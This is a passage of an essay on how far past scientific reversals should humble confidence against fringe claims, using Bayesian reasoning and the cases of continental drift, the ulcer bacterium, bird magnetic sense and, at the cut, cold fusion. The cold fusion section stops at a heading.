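# Humility about fringe beliefs: the argument from past reversals, its limits, and what it means for AI forecasts

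## What the norm asks, and the argument behind it

Humility about fringe beliefs is the norm that people who find a claim very unlikely should hold that opinion with less confidence than they feel, because earlier experts rejected some claims just as firmly and were wrong. A fringe claim is one that most specialists in the relevant field do not take seriously at a given time, and the mainstream is whatever most of them accept or seriously debate. The norm reflects an old problem in the philosophy of science. Researchers have to protect established results, or they would spend their time re-arguing settled questions, but they also depend on people who break with those results. Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn both wrote about this tension in the late 1950s, and Popper granted that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth.

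Critics have urged the norm particularly on the rationalists, a community that grew up around the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and tries to reason in explicit probabilities. Rationalists aim to revise their credences, the probabilities they give to claims, by Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for taking account of new evidence. An introductory LessWrong post, *What is Bayesianism?*, says the site's purpose is to help its readers "become good Bayesians". It adds that this outlook ought to make people question their beliefs more, since today's beliefs rest on yesterday's, and so on back to childhood.

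Critics complain that in practice rationalists dismiss unlikely hypotheses too quickly and too confidently. This complaint came up often in 2023, when LessWrong users discussed allegations that the US government was hiding craft of non-human origin. *Dealing with UFO claims* objects that rationalists responded to the news by immediately estimating the probability that aliens exist, when they could have said "I don't know" and asked for hearings in Congress. *Point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who had argued among other things that aliens who wanted to leave us alone would have left no sightings. It replies that a civilisation could have several motives at once. A third post, *Using Bayes to dismiss fringe phenomena*, comes closest to what the critics describe, since its stated aim is to find firm grounds for dismissing such phenomena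 before anyone investigates them.

These complaints confuse putting a probability on a claim with dismissing it. Someone who says "one in a thousand" tells others roughly how much evidence would change their mind, which they wouldn't do by saying "obvious nonsense". But people can also use a low probability as an excuse to stop looking, and that is a fault even when the probability is right.

### Four things that "be humble" can mean

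Advice to be humble about a fringe claim may concern belief, inquiry, manners or action. As advice about belief, it means raising one's credence in the claim. For inquiry, it means continuing to investigate the claim, or at least not obstructing those who want to. For manners, it means only not ridiculing people who believe the claim. For action, it means hedging by taking precautions in case the claim is true. A person can follow any one of these while ignoring the others.

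The idea that birds steer by the Earth's magnetic field dates from 1859, and a zoologist in the early 1960s had decent reasons to doubt it. A string of experiments had failed to show any response to magnets, nobody knew how a nervous system could register such a weak field, and the discovery in the 1950s that birds use the sun and the stars seemed to leave nothing for a magnetic sense to explain. That zoologist could have given the idea a 1% chance of being true and still lent a doctoral student the equipment to test it. In 1966 the student Wolfgang Wiltschko and his professor, Fritz Merkel, used electric coils to shift magnetic north around European robins, and the birds changed the direction of their migratory activity to match. Colleagues only had to allow the experiment, whether or not they believed in the magnetic sense.

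Hedging also differs from belief because it depends on what is at stake. A precaution is worth taking when one's credence in the claim, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent if the claim is true, exceeds the burden of taking it. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in obstetrics in nineteenth-century Vienna, proposed that physicians carried childbed fever to their patients on their hands. A colleague who gave him one chance in twenty of being right should still have washed, since washing takes minutes and the fever could be fatal. By the same rule, a small credence does not justify acting on a fringe claim when that means giving up a treatment that works, because the sacrifice is large.

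### What makes a claim fringe

The word "fringe" usually carries a verdict, and an argument about whether to take fringe claims seriously cannot start from a definition that already calls them false. The philosopher of science Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, offers one that leaves the question open. She proposes three measures:

- **Sociological:** how far the theory is absent from the peer-reviewed journals and other forums of the relevant discipline.
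- **Cognitive:** whether it puts anomalies in the foreground, or reinterprets familiar data through unconventional concepts.
- **Normative:** how many of the usual norms of science it defies.

She lists seven norms for the last measure. A theory should have evidence that scientists in the field would accept. It should fit established theories, facts and laws, have at least a potential mechanism, and be internally consistent. It should also be parsimonious, rest on controlled experiments, and come from someone with relevant training. Parapsychology counts as fringe on all three measures because its claims are mostly missing from psychology journals, centre on apparent precognition, and lack a convincing mechanism.

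All of these are matters of degree, and all of them can change. A theory's standing depends on the period, so the same theory can be fringe in 1950 and mainstream in 1970 even though nature has not changed. Standing also doesn't settle whether a theory is true. Gradowski disagrees both with writers who treat the fringe as pioneering by definition and with those who treat it as ignorant by definition.

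Although the definition of "fringe" leaves open whether a theory is true, some of the features it picks out still count as evidence. Other things equal, a theory is less likely to be true if it conflicts with well-tested laws and has no support from controlled experiments. A proposer's lack of a degree is much weaker evidence. Absence from journals is hard to interpret, because editors may have excluded the theory for being bad or may never have looked at it. So some of the facts that make a claim fringe may be good reasons to reject it, even though the label itself is a poor one.

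### Tolerance without belief

Gradowski asks scientists to tolerate fringe theories, not to believe them, and her argument depends on that distinction. She defines epistemic tolerance as the ability of a person or community to let others pursue an alternative hypothesis, which at a minimum means not interfering with the research. People can tolerate only theories they do not hold. Biologists believe in the double helix, so it would be odd to say they "tolerate" it, but they could tolerate someone who wanted to revive Linus Pauling's rival three-strand model while still thinking that person wrong.

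In her account, intolerance comes in degrees. The mildest forms are inattention, neglect and disregard. Dismissal and flat denial are stronger, and the strongest is derision, where opponents find a theory offensive and work to suppress it. People are also more tolerant of some theories than others. The chemist Henry Bauer wrote a book arguing for the existence of the Loch Ness monster but rejected other reported creatures, and UFOs, as impossible under scientific law.

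She admits that the line between tolerance and belief can blur. Scientists who think that only one theory of a subject can be right may slide from entertaining a rival to accepting it, and she cites Bauer's interest in non-viral theories of AIDS as an example. She also grants that loud public criticism sometimes helps a theory mature by forcing its defenders to answer. Her conclusion is about research practice. She argues that intolerance harms science by delaying good work. In her revision of the paper, *Fringe Theories* (2026), she says more cautiously that historical precedent suggests intolerance can do such harm.

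### The argument, step by step

The usual argument for humility goes further than tolerance and asks people to change what they believe. It has four steps:

1. Some claims that experts ridiculed later won acceptance.
2. The experts who dismissed those claims felt as sure as we feel about the claims we dismiss today.
3. We cannot tell by introspection whether our case is like theirs.
4. So we should be less sure than we are.

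History supports the opening premise well. Continental drift is the standard example, and Gradowski collects many others. Fifteen journals rejected the paper in which Lynn Margulis argued that parts of complex cells descend from free-living bacteria. For over half a century, cell specialists thought the Golgi body, now a textbook part of the cell, was an artefact of bad staining. Sailors reported glowing "milky seas" 235 times between 1915 and 1993, and scientists attributed the reports to hallucination until 2005, when researchers found a match in old satellite images.

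There is also good evidence that the doubters felt sure. In 1879 the zoologist Alfred Newton wrote in *Nature* that he had thought the magnetic hypothesis about birds "set at rest for ever". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reports that in 1823 Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas declared it almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood. Within forty years chemists had isolated and analysed haemoglobin.

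The argument is weakest where it relies on introspection. People can't tell from a feeling of certainty whether it is justified, but they can ask whether anyone has run the decisive test, how many independent groups have tried, and whether the claim has gained or lost support as instruments improved. Past cases differ on these questions. With the milky seas, satellite data and a water sample had existed for years before anyone examined them, so the doubters had not looked. With the birds, several people had looked and found nothing. Newton's certainty was excessive in 1879, but a low credence in 1960 was a reasonable response to the evidence, even though the claim was true. A history of errors made without looking is weak evidence against a rejection that follows repeated tests.

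### Why "some" is not enough

The argument also leaves out how many claims experts have ridiculed in total. Suppose ten ridiculed claims have won acceptance. If experts had ridiculed twenty claims, ridicule would be no guide at all, but if they had ridiculed ten thousand, it would be an excellent guide, wrong once in a thousand times. The list of ten is the same in both cases, so studying it more carefully can't show which case is the real one.

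Even people with good judgement will sometimes reject claims that are true. A person who rejects five thousand separate claims, giving each a credence of one in a thousand, expects about five of them to be true. If five turn out to be true, the person's credences were right. Five hundred would show gross overconfidence. We cannot tell which of these cases we are in from an anecdote about one famous reversal.

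The astronomer Carl Sagan said that people laughed at Columbus and at Robert Fulton, the steamboat builder, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Gradowski traces the line to 1974; Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012) quotes a longer version from Sagan's book *Broca's Brain*. The joke is aimed at people who argue that they must be right because they are persecuted, as Galileo was, and Galileo was right. Science or Not credits this argument's nickname, the "Galileo gambit", to a blogger who wrote as Orac in 2005. The argument fails because, even if every great discoverer had been ridiculed, it would not follow that many ridiculed people are great discoverers.

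The physicist Ted Bunn gives the same reply in *They laughed at Galileo* and also claims that lone geniuses almost never overturn a hostile establishment. Physicists took Einstein seriously almost at once, and the only modern exception Bunn could think of was continental drift. His claim seems too strong, because Gradowski's cases show that scientists in several fields scornfully resisted correct ideas for a long time, whether or not the people involved were lone geniuses. But she compiled her list by looking for fringe theories that succeeded, so it cannot show that such successes are common, and she concedes that the great majority of fringe theories seem to fail.

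Her answer to that concession is that if scientists refuse to work on fringe theories, the theories will fail for lack of work, and we will learn little from their failure. This is a fair point about a claim that nobody has examined, but a much weaker one when well-equipped laboratories have tested the claim and found nothing. Sagan's joke refutes people who infer that they are right because others laugh at them. It doesn't count against tolerance, because someone who asks only for a hearing hasn't made that inference.

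### The pessimistic induction

A second historical argument, the pessimistic induction, says that scientists have rejected most of the theories they once accepted, so they will probably reject today's theories as well. The usual source is *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981), which argues against scientific realists, who hold that the success of mature theories in explaining and predicting is good evidence that they are approximately true. Laudan lists theories that worked well in their day but whose central objects, as far as we now know, do not exist, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance supposedly released by burning bodies), caloric (heat as a fluid) and the aether (a medium supposed to carry light). He guessed that for every successful theory that still seems to refer to real things, one could find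 half a dozen once-successful theories that do not.

Laudan presented that ratio as a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to treating the list as an induction. First, nobody has settled how to count theories or what qualifies as success or failure, so the sample is hard to assess. Second, a blanket prediction of failure leaves out the evidence for each present theory, which is often far better than the evidence physicians had for the four humours. Many realists add that the parts of old theories that produced successful predictions tend to survive. For instance, Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light passed intact into James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, although physicists later gave up the aether Fresnel had assumed. Others read Laudan more narrowly, as denying that success proves truth but making no forecast about current science.

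Even if the pessimistic forecast is right, it does little to support any particular fringe claim. Suppose a reader of Laudan goes from 20% to 80% confident that the current theory of some subject is fundamentally wrong. That 80% has to cover every alternative, including the ones nobody has thought of yet. If half of it goes to those and fifty known rivals share the rest equally, each rival rises from 0.2% to 0.8%, which is still very unlikely. The induction also applies to the rivals, since they too are theories that people devised on limited evidence. And if successors keep the well-tested equations of the theories they replace, a fringe claim that contradicts those equations gains nothing when the old theory is replaced.

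### How much should evidence move a sceptic?

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to say what a reasonable response to evidence looks like. The calculation needs two inputs. The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be true, which serves as the starting credence. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One writes the starting credence as odds and multiplies by the ratio:

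odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Take a kind of claim with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, so that the odds are 1 to 999. Now evidence arrives with a likelihood ratio of 20, which is respectable: an observation twenty times more likely if the claim is true. The odds become 20 to 999, or about 2%. The claim is twenty times more credible than before and still almost certainly false. To reach 50% the evidence would need a ratio of 999, in round numbers a thousand. Other starting points give these results:

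| Starting credence | After evidence with a ratio of 20 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 999,999 |
| 0 | 0 | no ratio is enough |

Several weaker pieces of evidence can together reach a ratio of a thousand, because the ratios of independent observations multiply. Two observations with a ratio of 20 each raise a credence of 1 in 1,000 to 29%, and a third raises it to 89%. This calculation is valid only if the observations are independent. If three ships' crews who had never heard of milky seas described the same glow, their reports would be strong evidence. If they had all grown up on the same sailors' tale, the second and third reports would add little to the first, and someone who multiplied the ratios anyway would end up far too confident.

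The starting credence is also open to dispute, because a claim belongs to many reference classes. In a comment on *Using Bayes to dismiss fringe phenomena*, one reader objected that the 3,200 "observations" in a study of unexplained aerial phenomena were probably 3,200 reports of something strange. A 22% share of those would describe what people bother to report, not the chance that any given observation is of something unexplained. Two careful people who choose different classes can start with credences that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, and the table shows how much of that gap remains after they see the same evidence.

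The odds form also makes the argument from introspection more precise. If experts feel equally certain whether they are right or wrong to dismiss a claim, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's credence. Someone who went from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 only because of that feeling should go back up. The argument gives no reason to change an estimate of 1 in 1,000 that came from the base rate.

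The bottom row of the table shows the reason for Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving a credence of exactly zero or one to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. Zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero, so someone who starts there can never learn otherwise. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley's own example was the moon being made of green cheese. He wrote that one should give this a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would leave one unmoved. The rule demands very little, since it forbids zero without settling whether a claim deserves one chance in a hundred or one in a million, and most disputes about fringe claims are over that range.

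## Continental drift and ulcer bacteria: two claims that won acceptance

Whether a past rejection should worry today's doubters depends on what the claim's critics could have known at the time. Geologists took about fifty years to accept that continents move, and doctors took about ten to accept that a bacterium causes most stomach and duodenal ulcers. People still argue about whether even ten years was too slow.

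### Wegener's evidence

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, had been reading geology seriously for about four months when he told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt in January 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He was a reputable scientist, and the physicist James Trefil points out that he directed one of Germany's major research institutions and that his 1915 book started a debate.

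Mapmakers had noticed since at least 1596 that South America looks as if it fits against Africa. Wegener saw the same thing in an atlas and found that the fit improved if he matched the edges of the continental shelves instead of the shorelines. He then learned that Brazil and West Africa share fossil plants and animals. Geologists already knew this, and most explained it by land bridges that had later sunk into the ocean.

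Wegener thought the land bridges were physically impossible. Gravity measurements had shown that continents float on the denser rock beneath them, as icebergs float in water, a principle called isostasy. A bridge of light continental rock therefore could not have sunk to the ocean floor. If no bridge had ever joined the continents, he reasoned, they must once have lain side by side. Mountain belts and rock formations on the two sides of the Atlantic also lined up when he fitted the continents together.

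His most striking evidence was the scratched bedrock and rubble that glaciers had left in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia roughly 300 million years ago. If the continents had always been in their present places, ice must have covered most of the southern hemisphere and reached into the tropics, yet nobody had found a confirmed glacial deposit of that age in the north. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Validation of Continental Drift*, explains that the puzzle disappears if the southern continents were once joined over the South Pole. Glaciers that seemed to have climbed into South America from the open ocean had come from Africa, and the north had no ice sheets because the North Pole lay in the middle of an ocean.

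### What geologists held against it

Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. He suggested the tides and the slight forces that the Earth's rotation produces. In 1924 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed with a few calculations that these were far too weak. He also argued from the behaviour of earthquake waves that the mantle, the thick layer of rock under the crust, was too stiff to let the crust move. The philosophers Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, think Wegener was right about a great deal but agree that his proposed mechanism was easy to refute.

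He also made a testable prediction, and it was badly wrong. Explorers had measured the longitude of Sabine Island, off eastern Greenland, in 1823, 1870 and 1906. According to a 1934 newspaper report, *Wegener Theory*, he compared the three positions and concluded that Greenland was moving west by about thirty metres a year. *Continental Drift*, by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, gives the average speed of the plates as 3 to 10 centimetres a year, so his figure was hundreds of times too high. He had mistaken errors in the old longitudes for motion. An international campaign measured longitudes again between 1925 and 1933 and found no significant movement. The campaign could not have settled the matter, because even at 10 centimetres a year a continent would have moved less than a metre in that time, too little for the instruments of the day to detect.

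Fossil specialists also opposed Wegener. The Generalist Academy's *Science wars* (2019) quotes the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who complained in 1943 that supporters of drift with no special competence were overruling nearly every palaeontologist. Simpson compared fossil mammals on different continents and found no sign that the continents had recently been joined. In 1944 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit pointed out that geologists already had evidence that the Atlantic opened in the age of the dinosaurs, long before most of those mammals lived. Simpson had refuted Wegener's dates, which were much too recent, but not drift itself.

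Some of the criticism was personal. Philip Lake wrote in 1922 that Wegener was not seeking the truth but "advocating a cause", according to *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a collection of reactions from the Indian ocean-information centre INCOIS. Discover's *Continental Drift* reports that others diagnosed him with "moving crust disease and wandering pole plague". Wegener died on an expedition in Greenland in 1930, and interest in his theory faded soon afterwards.

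Gradowski reports that very little work on drift appeared anywhere between 1930 and 1960, and none in *Nature* before 1960. She relies on the geophysicist Fred Vine, who wrote in 1977 that it was as though no "self-respecting geologist" in the northern hemisphere would risk a full-length article on drift. Her claim about *Nature* can only be true of full-length articles, because the journal printed a warm review of Wegener's book in 1922 that compared the theory, if it held up, to the work of Copernicus. The neglect was also mostly in the northern hemisphere. Du Toit published a book of geological evidence for drift, *Our Wandering Continents*, in 1937, but few North American geologists took notice.

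### How magnetic stripes tested the idea

In the 1950s, two British groups of physicists, led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, reopened the question of continental drift while studying how the Earth's magnetic field had behaved in the past. When lava cools, its iron-bearing minerals line up with the field, so an old rock preserves the direction of the magnetic pole at the time it formed. In many old rocks, that direction did not match the pole's present position.

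The continents must have moved relative to one another. If only the pole had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent would point to the same ancient pole, and measurements from India and Australia showed that they did not. Lumen Learning's *Developing the Theory* dates the successful use of this evidence for drift to 1956, when Runcorn published a paper and Warren Carey spoke at a symposium.

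In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess revived an explanation that the British geologist Arthur Holmes had offered around 1929. Slow currents of hot rock rise through the mantle at the ridges that run down the middle of the oceans. They force the sea floor apart, and old sea floor sinks back at deep trenches. The continents move with the rock around them, so they don't have to plough through the ocean floor. This explanation greatly weakened the most serious physical objection to Wegener's theory.

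Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Vine with Drummond Matthews in Britain, independently saw how to test this. By then geophysicists had shown that the Earth's magnetic field flips from time to time, so that north and south change places. If the sea floor is spreading, the following should happen:

1. Lava comes up along a ridge, cools, and takes on the direction of the field at that moment.
2. As the floor spreads, newer lava splits the strip of older rock in two and pushes the halves away on either side.
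3. The field flips, and the next strip of lava takes on the opposite direction.
4. After many flips the floor carries parallel stripes that alternate in direction, and the pattern on one side of the ridge mirrors the pattern on the other.

The widths of the stripes are also part of the test, because a longer interval between flips should leave a wider stripe. If the floor on each side of the ridge moves away at 2 centimetres a year, an interval of a million years leaves a 20-kilometre-wide stripe on each side. The flips come at irregular intervals, so the widths should follow the same irregular sequence, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

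Much of the data already existed. The US Office of Naval Research had funded studies of the sea floor for military reasons since the Second World War, and ships had collected many magnetic readings. Oreskes writes that British and American scientists had confirmed the prediction of mirrored magnetic stripes by 1966. In Bayesian terms, this evidence had an enormous likelihood ratio, because people who believed in a fixed sea floor had no reason to expect such stripes. A geologist who had given drift one chance in a thousand could reasonably have ended up convinced.

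In 1967 and 1968, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, showed that one could describe the crust's movements as rotations of rigid pieces on a sphere. The resulting theory, plate tectonics, became the framework for all of earth science within a few years. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* quotes Oreskes as saying that more than two dozen scientists did the key work.

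Geologists in the late 1960s therefore accepted a modified version of Wegener's proposal. He was right that the continents had once been together and had moved apart, but wrong about the cause, the speed, and what moves (plates that include ocean floor, not continents alone).

### Was the rejection unreasonable?

Oreskes rejects the common textbook explanation that geologists dismissed drift because nobody could supply a mechanism. Reginald Daly, a geologist at Harvard, proposed that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish physicist John Joly thought that heat from radioactivity periodically melted the rock beneath the continents, freeing them to move. Holmes proposed that currents in the mantle carried them, and geologists read his papers widely. Many of them thought he had found the cause, but American opposition did not soften.

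She traces that opposition to American geologists' existing commitments. They believed that a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have picked one and then looked for support. They had also built very accurate gravity maps using John Henry Pratt's model of isostasy, in which the crust floats to a uniform depth. Drift contradicted that model because it implied that collisions would make the crust thicker in some places than in others. They also interpreted the past by assuming that it resembled the present, whereas drift implied that the present arrangement of land and climate was only one of many over time.

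In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, suggested that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen between the continents and later subsided. Oreskes notes that nobody had any evidence for these strips apart from the fossils they were supposed to explain. Geologists still widely accepted the idea.

Fano and Macchia doubt some of this account. They cite the philosopher Ronald Giere on Rollin Chamberlin, a Chicago geologist who listed eighteen objections to Wegener in 1926. Chamberlin's father had made the method of several hypotheses famous, but Chamberlin seemed more concerned with protecting his father's theory of how the Earth formed than with following that method. Fano and Macchia also say that the argument from gravity was a fallacy, because the fit between Pratt's model and the American data did not show that a rival model would fail to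 fit them.

They then estimate how probable drift should have seemed in the early 1930s. They start at 5%, a low figure because the theory was so speculative, and assign probabilities to six kinds of evidence. The last column here is the likelihood ratio that follows from their numbers:

| Evidence | Probability if drift is true | Probability if drift is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of past climates in the wrong places | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
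| Matching fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks across the Atlantic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Jigsaw fit of the continents | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct measurement of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American gravity data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The ratios multiply to 81. A starting credence of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, which become 81 to 19, a credence of 81% in drift. Fano and Macchia conclude that it was not rational to reject the theory, or at least that it was rational to pursue it.

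The calculation is useful mainly because it shows where people could disagree. The paper correctly reports that small changes to the starting credence hardly matter, but changes to the ratios matter a lot. A geologist who thought that land bridges explained the fossils just as well as drift would replace one of the 9s with a 1 and end with a credence of 32%. Someone who gave the climate, fossil and rock evidence a ratio of 3 each would end at 14%. The calculation has no row for Jeffreys's argument that the mantle was too stiff, and a geophysicist would certainly have added one. It is also hard to choose these numbers fairly when we already know that the continents move.

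So a geologist in 1930 could have honestly weighed the evidence and still thought drift was probably false. A geologist who thought it not worth investigating is much harder to defend. Weber and Šešelja reach a similar view in *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate*. They argue that Wegener's theory deserved further work but not yet acceptance, and that Holmes's model was promising but too tentative to justify accepting drift. They were replying to Pellegrini's *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (2019), which argues that explaining the dispute by evidence and reasoning leaves out important parts of it. The two positions are closer than they look, since Weber and Šešelja grant that a community can be biased even when the main turns in a debate have scientific reasons.

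Historians also disagree about how strong the case against drift was in the United States. Many treat a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists in New York as the turning point. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this, arguing that Americans had discussed drift extensively before then and that the symposium papers did not justify rejecting every form of the idea.

### Did ridicule hold back the research?

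Gradowski presents continental drift as one of two detailed cases of intolerance delaying research. She argues that the stigma led geologists to neglect important lines of work. She adds that, by geologists' own accounts, the delay held up a global understanding of where earthquakes and volcanoes occur and made the search for natural resources less efficient.

There is some direct evidence for this. Vine's remark about self-respecting geologists describes people who kept quiet to protect their reputations. Schuchert, whose own maps of the ancient world relied on land bridges, reportedly refused as an editor to publish Holmes's proposal in the late 1920s. Useful work was also possible with the methods of the time. In 1923, after Daly lobbied for the money, the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for du Toit to compare the rocks of South America with those he knew in South Africa. Du Toit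 found strong support for drift. Northern geologists sent few such expeditions in the 1930s, though they could have sent more at modest cost.

But the evidence that changed most minds could not have arrived much sooner. It required sensitive measurements of weak magnetism in rocks, a record of how often Earth's magnetic field had flipped, and magnetic surveys of large areas of ocean, which a navy paid for. Geologists in 1935 would have had none of these even if they had been more tolerant. More tolerant geologists would probably have collected more of the older kind of evidence while they waited, and might have recognised the importance of the new evidence faster once it existed. Ridicule therefore explains part of the delay, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it.

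Her other detailed case, the magnetic sense of birds, supports her less well. Biologists did scorn the idea, and in 1879 August Weismann called it "absurd" and "magical" in *Nature*. But the failed experiments she lists run from 1927 into the 1960s and include the obvious one of giving a carrier pigeon a magnet, so the trouble lay in the methods. The American biologist William Keeton reported in 1971 that magnets confused homing pigeons under cloud but not in sunshine. This suggests that earlier trials failed because a pigeon that can see the sun does not need a magnetic compass. Other researchers remained very sceptical even after the successful robin experiment of 1966, which was reasonable after so many failures.

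### The ulcer bacterium

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed a corkscrew-shaped bacterium in samples from patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Barry Marshall, a young doctor, joined him in studying it. According to Good Morning America, they grew it only after someone accidentally left the cultures over a long holiday weekend. Doctors at the time believed that excess acid caused ulcers and that nothing could live in stomach acid. The bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, survives by producing ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it.

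Warren and Marshall became convinced that the bacterium *H. pylori* caused ulcers as well as gastritis. Finding it in patients did not prove this, since bacteria might settle in tissue that something else had damaged. To show that infection comes first, they needed to infect a healthy stomach, but the bacterium would not grow in their laboratory mice. So in July 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it. The Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling* says a technician scraped the contents of two petri dishes into a beaker of beef broth. Upworthy Science's *He Poisoned Himself to Find a Cure for Stomach Ulcers* reports that tests beforehand had found no *H. pylori* in his stomach. Within days he was ill, and an examination found marked inflammation with the bacteria clustered around it.

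Marshall's experiment on himself showed that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach. He was the only subject, and he developed gastritis, not an ulcer. Popular accounts often exaggerate the result. The American Museum of Natural History, in *The Bacteria and "The Guinea Pig Doctor"*, writes that by infecting himself he proved that antibiotics could cure ulcers. A careful doctor who thought the ulcer theory unlikely should have found it more likely after hearing about the experiment, but could still have doubted that killing the bacterium would help patients.

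Only treatment trials could settle whether the bacteria caused ulcers. Drugs that reduce acid already healed most ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back after patients stopped treatment. Researchers therefore had to follow patients for a year or more to see whether ulcers stayed away once the infection was gone.

Marshall, Warren and their colleagues published a trial of 100 patients in *The Lancet* in 1988. Among patients whose ulcers had healed, 84% of those who still carried the bacterium relapsed within a year, against 21% of those who had lost it. The comparison was imperfect because the people who cleared the infection might have differed from the others in other ways. Later trials compared treatments directly. In 1992 a group in Houston under David Graham reported that duodenal ulcers returned in 95% of patients who received only an acid-reducing drug and in 12% of those who were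 also treated for the bacterium. In a double-blind trial in Vienna, published in 1993, 104 patients received an acid-reducing drug with either antibiotics or placebos. Ulcers returned within a year in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group.

In 1994 a consensus panel of the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the infection appears to be an important contributor to ulcers, and recommended antibiotics for infected patients. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

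### Was Marshall persecuted?

Marshall said that to specialists, the claim that a germ caused ulcers was "like saying the Earth is flat". Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and came across as a zealot.

The physician Kimball Atwood argued in the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer* in 2004 that the story of persecution over the bacterial theory of ulcers is largely a myth. In his view, the medical world responded roughly as it should have to a surprising claim, by doubting it, testing it in trials that needed about a decade, and accepting it when good evidence came in.

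The dates mostly support him. Researchers had to find drug combinations that reliably cleared the infection, recruit and treat patients, wait a year to see who relapsed, and then repeat the work in other hospitals. The first large relapse trial appeared in 1988, the Viennese one in 1993, and the NIH panel's recommendation in 1994. If doctors had welcomed Marshall's claim in 1984, they might have saved a few years by starting more trials earlier, but they would still have needed the follow-up.

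Tanenbaum (2005) takes the other side in *Delayed Gratification*, writing that decades passed after 1983 before most doctors prescribed antibiotics for ulcers. "Decades" seems too strong, since she wrote only twenty-two years later and the NIH panel had endorsed the treatment halfway through that period. But she is right to distinguish what researchers accept from what doctors do. A family doctor still prescribing antacids in 1996 was ignoring evidence that specialists already had, and Atwood's defence of the decade of trials does not apply to that doctor.

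An earlier case provides a stronger reply. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* discusses John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner who began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in the late 1950s, more than twenty years before Marshall and Warren. The Greek medical authorities fined him, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his manuscript. His critics had a fair complaint, because he had many patients but no controlled trial. In the discussion there, a reader objects that plausibility is a weak guide because it depends on what we happen to know. For example, doctors could dismiss Lykoudis because they were sure, wrongly, that the stomach was sterile.

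### Stigma or missing evidence

Whether stigma delayed the acceptance of a true claim depends partly on what its opponents could have done with the tools they had. If researchers kept testing the claim without success, or had to wait for an instrument or a year of follow-up, more tolerance would have helped little. If they left easy tests undone, or editors rejected finished work because of its subject, stigma probably did delay acceptance.

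By this standard, the delay in accepting Marshall's claim about ulcers was mostly the time needed to get evidence from his trials, and the long delay in accepting that birds have a magnetic sense was also mostly due to a lack of evidence. This was only partly true of continental drift, whose opponents could not have surveyed the magnetism of the Atlantic floor in 1935 but could have paid for more fieldwork like du Toit's.

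Lykoudis's ulcer treatment is the clearest example of something people could have tested but didn't. By 1960 doctors had antibiotics, plenty of ulcer patients, and more than ten years' experience of randomised trials. Nobody can be sure that his particular mixture would have worked, but finding out would have taken a hundred patients and a year or two.

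## Cold fusion: a claim that failed and was tested again

Researchers around the world tested cold fusion within weeks of hearing about it, which nobody did for Lykoudis's ulcer treatment. Most found nothing, and by the end of 1989 the claim was fringe. It remains fringe, although since 2015 Google and a US government agency have each spent about $10 million re-examining it.

On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a tabletop. Fusion is the joining of light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the sun. They used a cell of heavy water, in which deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron, replaces ordinary hydrogen. They passed a current between a platinum electrode and a palladium one. The current split the water, and the palladium absorbed the deuterium.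 They said the cell gave off more heat than the electricity and any known chemical reaction could supply.

Fleischmann was a leading electrochemist and had worked with palladium and deuterium for about forty years. He and Pons went to the press early because they feared that Steven Jones, at nearby Brigham Young University, would publish first.

### How the heat measurement worked

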